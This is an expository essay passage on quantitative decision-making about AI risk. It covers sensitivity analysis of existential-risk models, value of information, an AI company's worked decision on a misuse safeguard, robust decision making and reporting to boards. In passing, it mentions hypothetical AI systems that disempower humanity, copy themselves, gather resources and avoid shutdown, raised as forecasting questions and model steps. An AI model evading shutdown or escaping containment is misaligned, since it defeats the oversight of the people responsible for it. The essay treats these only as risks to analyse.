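Bates looked for the most informative steps by comparing the inputs in simulations where the final risk was below 3% with those where it was above 35%. This is Monte Carlo filtering with the middle of the distribution removed. One of the two most informative questions was whether people would deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic, but he set it aside because an AI that obeys such an order is not out of control. The other was containment, meaning whether an AI with some power could go on to disempower humanity. He suggested that the overall risk is very likely to be low if people have at least about a 60% chance of containing such an AI.

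The survey supports his interest in this step. Self-described experts gave the AI a 76% chance of success here, compared with 57% among all respondents, the only large difference between the two groups. But the essay is inconsistent, since its summary describes the difficulty of alignment as the best early sign of whether the risk is high or low.

He calls these results the value of information and says the world could save trillions of dollars by not building protective infrastructure it doesn't need. But he lists no options or costs, so the comparison shows only which steps separate high forecasts from low ones.

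### Opinions that go together

The mean is stable only if the inputs are independent, and opinions about AI risk probably are not. If one person gives each of six steps a probability of 20% and another gives each step 95%, their overall estimates are 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. If a simulation picks between the two people separately at each step, the mean drops to 3.6% and the median to 0.7%, because most of the simulated forecasts mix the two views in a way neither person holds.

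Bates says that the method is "incredibly brittle" when inputs are correlated. In reply to critics, he multiplied each respondent's own six answers together. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, which he considered tolerable for estimates that vary by factors of ten. The ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the Future Fund's original 15%. The rise in the ordinary mean matters more to anyone concerned with expected losses, though some of it comes from respondents who skipped questions.

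The Analytica model has the same weakness. The MTAIR project acknowledges in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* that the covariances between the inputs are probably not zero, but leaves them out. The project's demonstration that the mean doesn't change is therefore correct for a model with independent inputs, but doesn't establish that 5% is the right mean.

### Reversing the question

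Carlsmith's model requires six things to happen before there is a catastrophe. Other people think a catastrophe will happen unless several problems are solved first. The MTAIR project points out that if risk is modeled this second way, extra uncertainty has the opposite effect on the median risk estimate from the one it has in Carlsmith's model.

Two steps are enough to show this. Suppose that each has a probability of either 20% or 80%, equally likely and independent, so that its mean is 50%:

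| Structure | Risk using the mean of each step | Mean risk | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs both steps | 25% | 25% | 16% |
| Survival needs both steps | 75% | 75% | 84% |

Uncertainty about the steps seems to make the world safer in the first row and more dangerous in the second, though it doesn't change the mean in either. The effect reverses because survival in the second row depends on every step going well. Simply rewording each step as its opposite would not reverse it.

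The two structures also start from very different levels of risk, and that difference does matter for decisions. Which one is better depends on how the world works. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* summarises the case for each. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that many groups are building powerful AI and that any one of them could cause a catastrophe, so survival needs a lot to go right. Others reply that humanity has survived earlier dangers without a complete plan, so a model that requires one makes survival look too unlikely. The MTAIR project suggests treating the structure as uncertain and building both kinds of model, though it had built only Carlsmith's.

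### Growth against extinction

*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, models a decision about how long a society should use a technology that makes it richer every year but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop at any time, and then both the growth and the risk end.

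Let c be consumption, u(c) the utility of a year of life at that level and u′(c) the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, another year of AI gains about g × c × u′(c) and loses about δ × u(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets its starting value at about six, based on what people pay to reduce their risk of death. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or ten. Society should therefore continue until it is rich enough to value a year of life at ten times its annual consumption.

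How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, usually written γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Best time to stop | Growth in consumption by then | Chance of extinction by then | Highest risk worth taking for a 55-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | 40% |
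| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold | 2.4% | 7.7% |

The first row follows from the formula. With γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. It reaches 10 when that logarithm is 4. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk of extinction from one in three to about one in 23. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth would justify only a limited risk, about 14% when γ is 2. Whether to use AI at all doesn't depend on γ in this version, because a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption whatever γ is. The switching value for the yearly risk is 10% divided by six, or about 1.7%.

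Economists can estimate γ from how people behave when their income is at risk. Using that estimate to decide how much extinction risk is acceptable for everyone, including people not yet born, is a value judgement that no study can settle. Jones also finds that the acceptable risk is much larger if AI helps people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption. In a 2025 paper, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified under most of the assumptions he tries, even if future generations are given no weight.

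### When better AI does the research

A single input can also reverse a forecast about the speed of AI progress. If AI systems take over AI research, research labour could grow enormously while the supply of computer chips grows slowly. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research.

In a standard economic formula, the effect of extra labour on research output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Suppose the two start out equally important, and labour becomes 100 times as plentiful while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, output rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it only doubles, and adding more labour would not raise it further because experiments still need chips.

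Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from data on four AI developers between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline specification indicated that labour and computing power are substitutes, which would allow progress to accelerate. A second specification, using the same data, took into account that experiments on the largest models need more and more computing power. It indicated that the two inputs are complements, which would hold progress back. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the switching value of 1, and averaging them would give a number that neither specification supports.

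### The missing decision

Only Jones's model compares options, and none of these models has a published value of information. The cyber models and the survey forecasts can still show what most affects an estimate, but not whether improving that estimate is worth the expense.

Adding the missing part would not take much new computing. Murray and colleagues already generate thousands of samples of every input, and the regression method described earlier needs only those samples and a list of options with their costs. They would have to choose a safeguard, its price and the share of harm it prevents. They would also have to decide whose losses to count, since their totals cover damage worldwide, while a developer pays for only a small part of it.

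In the ransomware scenario, estimates from human and simulated experts can differ by more than a factor of ten. If a safeguard's price falls between the savings implied by the two sets of estimates, it would be worth buying under the human experts' estimates but not under the simulated experts'. Drawing more samples from either group would not settle which to believe.

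## What to do when one contested input settles the answer

The AI company could be in the same position as the buyer of a ransomware safeguard whose experts differ by a factor of ten. Suppose the company's experts disagree about p, the probability that an attempt at misuse succeeds. The low camp puts the mean of p at 0.02, as in the worked example, and the high camp puts it at 0.08. Both accept the log-spread of 1.2 and all the other figures.

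The same formula, applied correctly, gives opposite answers depending on which camp is right. If the low camp is right, buying the safeguard loses $20 million a year, as before. If the high camp is right, misuse costs $80 million a year and buying the safeguard gains $10 million.

### What the split shows

Under the model, the company should install the safeguard if the mean of p is above 0.06 and should not if it is below. Experts therefore only need to judge whether the mean is above 0.06, which is easier than estimating p. Those who hesitate between 0.01 and 0.05 do not need to choose, because both values are below the threshold.

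A single headline figure would hide how much the answer depends on p. With N and D at their means, the expected misuse loss is p times $1 billion, so a reported loss of $50 million a year reflects only the choice of p = 0.05, made here by averaging the two camps' estimates.

The split does not show which camp is right, because p is an input to the model. The model is still useful because it shows that outages and lawsuits are irrelevant to the company's choice, and it identifies the value of p at which the choice flips. Without the model, the camps would probably be arguing about whether misuse is a "serious" risk.

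Before saying that one input settles the answer, the analyst should check how much each camp's verdict depends on the other inputs. The low camp's verdict holds until N × D triples. The high camp's verdict fails if the true N × D is more than 25% below the assumed figure, as it would be if the company should expect 14 attempts a year instead of 20. So the camps also need to agree fairly closely about N and D.

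The camps also disagree about how much research is worth. Learning p exactly is worth $1.8 million a year to the low camp and $11.2 million to the high camp. The high camp already favours buying the safeguard, but it values the information more because its distribution is wide, with a 64% chance that p is below 0.06. In that case the company would be overpaying for the safeguard every year. If the company gives the camps equal weight, learning p is worth $11.5 million a year, and learning only which camp has the right mean is worth $5 million.

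The camps can still agree on some research. Both would pay for a study that revealed p for less than $1.8 million a year.

### Averages, regrets and limits

A company that cannot tell which side is right still has to choose. The table gives each option's total cost, which is the price of the safeguard plus the remaining misuse loss. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been.

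| Option | Cost if the low camp is right | Cost if the high camp is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | $40m | $70m | $20m |
| Do not install | $20m | $80m | $10m |

If the company averages the two camps' estimates with equal weights, installing costs $55 million and not installing costs $50 million, so it does not install. Installing becomes the better choice once the high camp has more than two-thirds of the weight. This threshold is more useful than the average because a board may find it easier to say whether it trusts the high camp more than twice as much as the other than to assign exact weights.

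*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so again the company does not install. With two options and two cases, it always gives the same answer as weighting the camps equally, although it uses no explicit weights. It is also sensitive to extreme opinions. If a single expert put the mean of p above 0.10, and the company counted that view as a third case, the regret of not installing would exceed $20 million and the rule would favor installing, however few people agreed with the expert.

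If the company chooses the option with the lowest worst-case cost, it installs the safeguard, because the worst case is $70 million with it and $80 million without it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods for combined models of the climate and the economy, describes this kind of rule as often too conservative.

The board's tolerability limit requires 99% confidence that the expected misuse loss is below $200 million a year. Neither camp thinks the company can meet this limit without a safeguard. The low camp would install the existing safeguard, which halves the loss. The high camp puts the chance of exceeding $200 million at 8.6% without that safeguard and 3.5% with it, so it would demand one that removes about 77% of the loss. If the company gives the high camp's view more than about 22% of the weight, the existing safeguard does not meet the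 limit.

The choice of rule therefore matters as much as the choice of expert, and a board that chooses its rule after seeing this table is in effect choosing the answer.

### Breaking the input into parts

A contested input often combines several quantities, some of which researchers can observe. Splitting the input into these quantities is the first thing to try, because it takes little effort and may show that the camps disagree about only one of them.

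Suppose both camps agree that an attempt without AI would succeed 1% of the time. They disagree about uplift, the factor by which the model's help multiplies that chance. The low camp's mean uplift is 2, the high camp's is 8, and the switching value is 6. Researchers can measure uplift by giving volunteers harmless tasks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet and leading language models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

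Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. These numbers are too small to show much either way, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with a modest harm to performance or with more than a doubling of the chance of success, but hardly with a fourfold rise.

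The forecasts made before the trial are a reason to be cautious about expert estimates. Specialists and skilled generalist forecasters expected 27% of the language-model group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. These forecasts were too high by a factor of about five for the first group and almost two for the second. Because success rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

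### What such a trial could buy

To see what a similar trial could do for the AI company, suppose it faced misuse of this kind. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 corresponds to a log-error of about 0.32. Assume, as before, that the gap between an experiment and a real attack has a log-spread of 0.9 and is as likely to raise the uplift as to lower it.

After a result of 1.4, the low camp's mean for p would barely move, from 0.02 to 0.021, while the high camp's would fall from 0.08 to about 0.025. Both means would then be well below 0.06, which would settle the dispute.

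The high camp could object to the assumption about the gap, but to keep its verdict, it would have to argue that real attackers typically get two to three times more uplift than the volunteers did. It has some grounds for this. The volunteers used models from mid-2025 with only four hours of training in how to use them, and developers have released much stronger models since. In addition, 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

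The high camp could also argue that gains compound. If an attack needed five steps and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the total uplift would be 5.8, close to the switching value. The trial does not support this, since its pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32. But the trial had so few successes that it is weak evidence against compounding.

The dispute is therefore now about the gap rather than the uplift. This is progress, because a second trial could use newer models or better-trained volunteers.

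The calculation also shows where to spend money. Before anyone knew the result, a trial with this precision would have been worth about $0.36 million a year to the low camp and $5.8 million to the high camp. Recruiting unlimited volunteers would have raised those figures only to $0.49 million and $6.5 million, because most of the remaining doubt would have been about the gap.

### Finding the questions that divide the camps

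No trial is possible for some contested inputs, such as the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe this century. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for events that would occur sooner and change people's minds.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compares 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, with 11 people concerned about AI, all specialists in the subject. Over eight weeks in 2023 the two groups read, debated and proposed questions that would have an answer by 2030. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The simple average of the final medians is about 10%, which is close to neither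 group's view, and any weighted average depends almost entirely on the weight given to the concerned group.

The institute measures a question's "value of information" by how much the answer is expected to change someone's forecast. Unlike the EVPPI, this measure involves no options or costs. The researchers express it as a share of what the person would learn from an infallible oracle. For the median participant, the best question scored about 5% among the concerned and 10% among the sceptics.

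One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar body that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely, but would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The concerned group thought it 25% likely and would worry somewhat less if it did not happen. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by an expected 5% or so, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

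The effects are this small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of the possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%. The groups also found different questions informative. Whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds was the second most informative question for the concerned group but was uninformative for the median sceptic. The most informative question for sceptics was whether skilled forecasters would change their minds.

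For *Conditional Trees* (2024), a second project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, most of them specialists in AI and existential risk, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters answered all 75 and estimated how each result would change their view of the risk. The researchers then compared a subset of these questions with popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Those in the subset with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The panel was small and the interviews took a lot of work, but the result suggests that the questions people find interesting are often not the ones that would change their minds.

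Some of the disagreement may not matter for decisions. One participant in the first project wrote that policy should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, so choosing between those probabilities would not change the policy that person supports. To find out how common this is, the researchers would have to ask participants which policies they would support at each probability.

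### An option that works for both camps

When no study can settle the matter in time, the company can look for an option that does tolerably well whichever side is right. This works best when the company can combine options or scale them down.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed this approach into a method called robust decision making. It is intended for deep uncertainty, which *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, defines as a situation in which the people with a stake in a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model or its inputs. The method reverses the usual order of work:

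1. List the options and the outcomes that people care about.
2. Run the model for every option over a wide range of input values, without assigning probabilities to them.
3. Find the combinations of values in which each option does badly.
4. Change the options, or add new ones, to reduce those failures, and run the model again.
5. Show the decision makers what remains to be traded off.

Suppose that the company finds a lighter safeguard that costs $8 million a year and removes 20% of the misuse loss:

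| Option | Net benefit, low camp right | Net benefit, high camp right | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | $10m |
| Full safeguard | −$20m | +$10m | −$5m | $20m |
| Light safeguard | −$4m | +$8m | +$2m | $4m |

The light safeguard has the best average and the smallest regret, although it is not the best option for either camp. It falls more than $10 million a year short of the full safeguard only if the average misuse loss is above about $107 million, so the company can now ask whether a loss that large is plausible. Learning which camp is right is worth $3 million a year instead of $5 million, because a wrong guess costs less.

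The method has weaknesses. Someone has to choose the range of values, and a wider range can make a different option look robust. Counting the share of cases in which an option succeeds also gives every case the same weight, which amounts to assigning probabilities that nobody has defended. The light safeguard would not satisfy the high camp under the board's confidence rule either.

### Deciding in stages

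A company that can change its mind later does not have to settle the dispute now. Suppose it will learn after one year which camp is right, and will then act on the answer. With equal weight on each camp and no discounting, its expected gain over five years is $20 million if it does nothing in the first year and $22 million if it uses the light safeguard that year. If it instead signed an unbreakable five-year contract for the full safeguard today, its expected loss would be $25 million.

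Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes made a similar comparison for climate policy in 1996. They found that an adaptive strategy, which adjusts emission cuts as evidence arrives, did better over a wide range of futures than a fixed plan for either small or large cuts.

The plan needs a trigger, an observation that will set off the next stage. The number of successful attacks is an obvious choice. Suppose p is exactly 0.02 or 0.08 and there are 20 attempts a year. A company that started with equal weights would put about 22% weight on the high camp after a year with no successes, 55% after one success and 84% after two. Two successes would be enough to justify the full safeguard, but they would have caused an average of $100 million of damage. If the high camp were right, there would be a 52% chance of fewer than two successes in the first year.

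A better trigger is one that comes before the damage, such as a test in which the model gives a certain amount of help. Holden Karnofsky has proposed a trigger of this kind, in which developers commit in advance to shut down a model if it shows a dangerous ability. Carpenter and colleagues discuss his proposal and ask what an AI-assisted biological weapon would look like and what losses it would cause. Any trigger is weak on this point, because a company has to know what it is watching for.

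The trigger also has to leave time to act. If installation takes six months, the company must set the threshold low enough to allow for whatever could happen in that time. Staging is a poor choice when the first failure could be catastrophic or when a release cannot be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a seven-stage procedure, labelled A to G, for making these choices. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets it out for plant operators who use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of how accidents could happen, to support a request to the regulator. In the first four stages, the analyst checks that the approach fits, compares the model's scope with the decision, deals with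 whatever the model omits, and assesses the uncertainty in the input values.

Stage E deals with doubt about the model itself. The analyst lists the assumptions, screens out those irrelevant to the request, and changes the rest to see whether the result still meets the regulator's acceptance guidelines. An assumption is "key" if a reasonable alternative could change whether the result meets the guidelines. This is the same test as for a decisive input, with a published limit in place of the switching value.

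In Stage F, before the regulator's review in Stage G, an operator whose result is in doubt can redefine the request, refine the analysis, add compensatory measures or commit to monitoring performance. For the AI company, the equivalents would be to release the model to fewer customers, study p, add the light safeguard or set a trigger.

The guidance also has an appendix on the state-of-knowledge correlation, which arises when the same limited information determines the values of several inputs in a nuclear risk model. Similarly, whatever makes p too low here may also make N and D too low.

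The procedure works partly because the NRC has published its limits and can refuse a request. AI developers mostly write their own limits, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes fast. An AI developer could still copy Stage E, since finding the key assumptions requires only a limit and a model.

### When the input is a value judgement

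Research can settle a dispute about facts, at least in principle, but not one about values. In the best-known example of a single input deciding a major policy analysis, the dispute is partly about values.

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. It estimated that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5% of world output every year, now and forever, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. Much of the loss was far in the future, so the result depended heavily on the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. Economists often calculate it as

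discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less just because it comes later, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption. Stern used 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for g, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, his most prominent critic, preferred 1.5% for δ, 2 for η and about 2% for g, which gives 5.5%. A loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

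Nordhaus put the Stern Review's low discount rate into his own climate model and found that the recommended carbon tax rose roughly tenfold. He also calculated that more than half of the review's estimated damage would occur after the year 2800. He concluded that the review's case for drastic immediate action depended on its discount rate and would not hold at a rate in line with market returns.

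In 2010 Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres criticised the sensitivity analysis that Stern's team had published in reply to such objections. Their paper, *Sensitivity analysis didn't help*, argued that the analysis came too late and explored too little to defend the conclusion, and that the estimates were too uncertain to prove either side's case. They thought a cost-benefit model could not settle whether to cut emissions, though they were not arguing against the cuts themselves.

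The discount rate mixes facts and values, and separating them makes the dispute smaller:

- The growth rate, g, is a forecast that evidence can improve.
- Stern's δ is partly factual. He gave future people the same weight as present ones, except for the chance that humanity dies out first. A rate of 0.1% a year implies about a 10% chance of extinction within a century, which is an estimate that people can argue about with evidence.
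- Whether a person's welfare should count for less because they will be born later is a value judgement. Market interest rates show how people save for themselves and their children, but not what they owe to strangers in 2200.

An analyst can separate some inputs to AI risk models in the same way. The damage from a successful attack, D, combines how many people it would harm, which is a factual question, with a price for that harm, which is a judgement. Whether the company should count harm to people outside it is another judgement. The curvature of utility in Jones's model of growth and extinction also combines a factual question with a judgement.

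Value judgements may be less common in these disputes than people expect. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, classifies the roots of disagreement over existential risk. About 40% concern models of cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% matters of fact, and 15% values or definitions. These figures depend on how the analysis separates the categories, and a small difference in values can still decide a policy. But the figures suggest that many people who say they have different values could make progress by comparing causal models.

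Some analysts apply minimax regret to value judgements too. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* cites a 2012 study that used it across different weights on economic growth and the environment. This shows which policies are not much worse than the best alternative under any of the weights, but it gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme values. It is usually better to report the results for each judgement separately and let someone accountable choose between them.

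### How people can abuse the result

An analyst who knows that the decision flips at 0.06 and wants to avoid buying the safeguard can report a mean of 0.05, and no one could prove it wrong. Rounding, dropping one expert, or using a median instead of a mean can also move the estimate across the threshold. Even an honest analyst may stop checking the inputs once the result looks right.

The best protection against manipulation is to fix the experts, ranges and decision rule in writing before anyone calculates the result. The people who set p should not benefit from the answer. Carpenter and colleagues similarly recommend separating scenario writers from underwriters. Publishing the switching value next to the chosen value makes manipulation easier to see, because readers then have reason to question a mean of 0.055.

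A call for more research can also be a way of delaying, which benefits whoever prefers the current situation. If the high camp is right, each year without the safeguard costs the company $10 million, so waiting two years for a study costs $20 million. A tobacco company wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 internal memo describing this delaying strategy.

These grounds do not justify dismissing every request for research, since in the example a good study is worth millions of dollars a year. Someone with a good reason to want a study should be able to say which result would change their mind. If no result would, the study has no value for the decision. They should also accept a deadline and an interim measure, such as the light safeguard, that does not simply give them what they wanted.

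The opposite abuse is to manufacture a dispute. A chart that shows two camps makes them look equal, even if one has nine experts with data and the other has one expert with none. The report should therefore give the reasons and evidence for each value, as well as the names of the people who support it.

### What a board or regulator needs to see

When a contested input decides the matter and the deadline has arrived, the honest course is to report two conditional conclusions. This also fits when several readers will use the same analysis and may hold different views. For the AI company, the central paragraph could read:

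> The safeguard is worth buying only if the mean probability of success is above 6%, and our experts are divided between 2% and 8%. Installing it when it isn't worth buying would cost about $20 million a year, and failing to install it when it is would cost about $10 million. A lighter safeguard would limit the loss from a wrong choice to $4 million. We recommend installing the lighter safeguard now and reviewing the decision in a year.

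The recommendation is important. A board that receives two conditional conclusions and nothing else may reasonably feel that the analysts have passed the problem to it. The rest of the report should give:

- the options and the decision rule, with the date on which the board agreed to the rule;
- the evidence for each contested value, and who holds it;
- which of the disagreements are about facts and which are about values;
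- whether the other inputs, moved together, could change the answer;
- what the model leaves out, and how large an omission would have to be to matter;
- what study or event could settle the dispute, what it would cost and when it would report;
- who will act if the trigger occurs.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, already covers part of this. Developers who sign it promise to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks, in words or numbers. They must include a safety margin for uncertainty in the risk assessment and in the effect of their safeguards. Their report to the AI Office must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

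That last requirement comes close to a switching value, but a developer could meet it with either a vague sentence about improving capabilities or a number, such as the uplift above which its safeguards would be inadequate. The code does not require developers to report each camp's values or the worth of further research, so a regulator who wanted these would have to request them.

The people who decide need to understand the report, however clear it is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each decision maker write a statement of what they understand, with evidence that they can explain the argument, make predictions from it and challenge it. The statement includes a list of what they do not understand and whether it matters. The team devised tests for this but has not yet tried them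 on real decision makers. A simple version for the AI company would be to ask each board member before the vote what value of p would change their mind.
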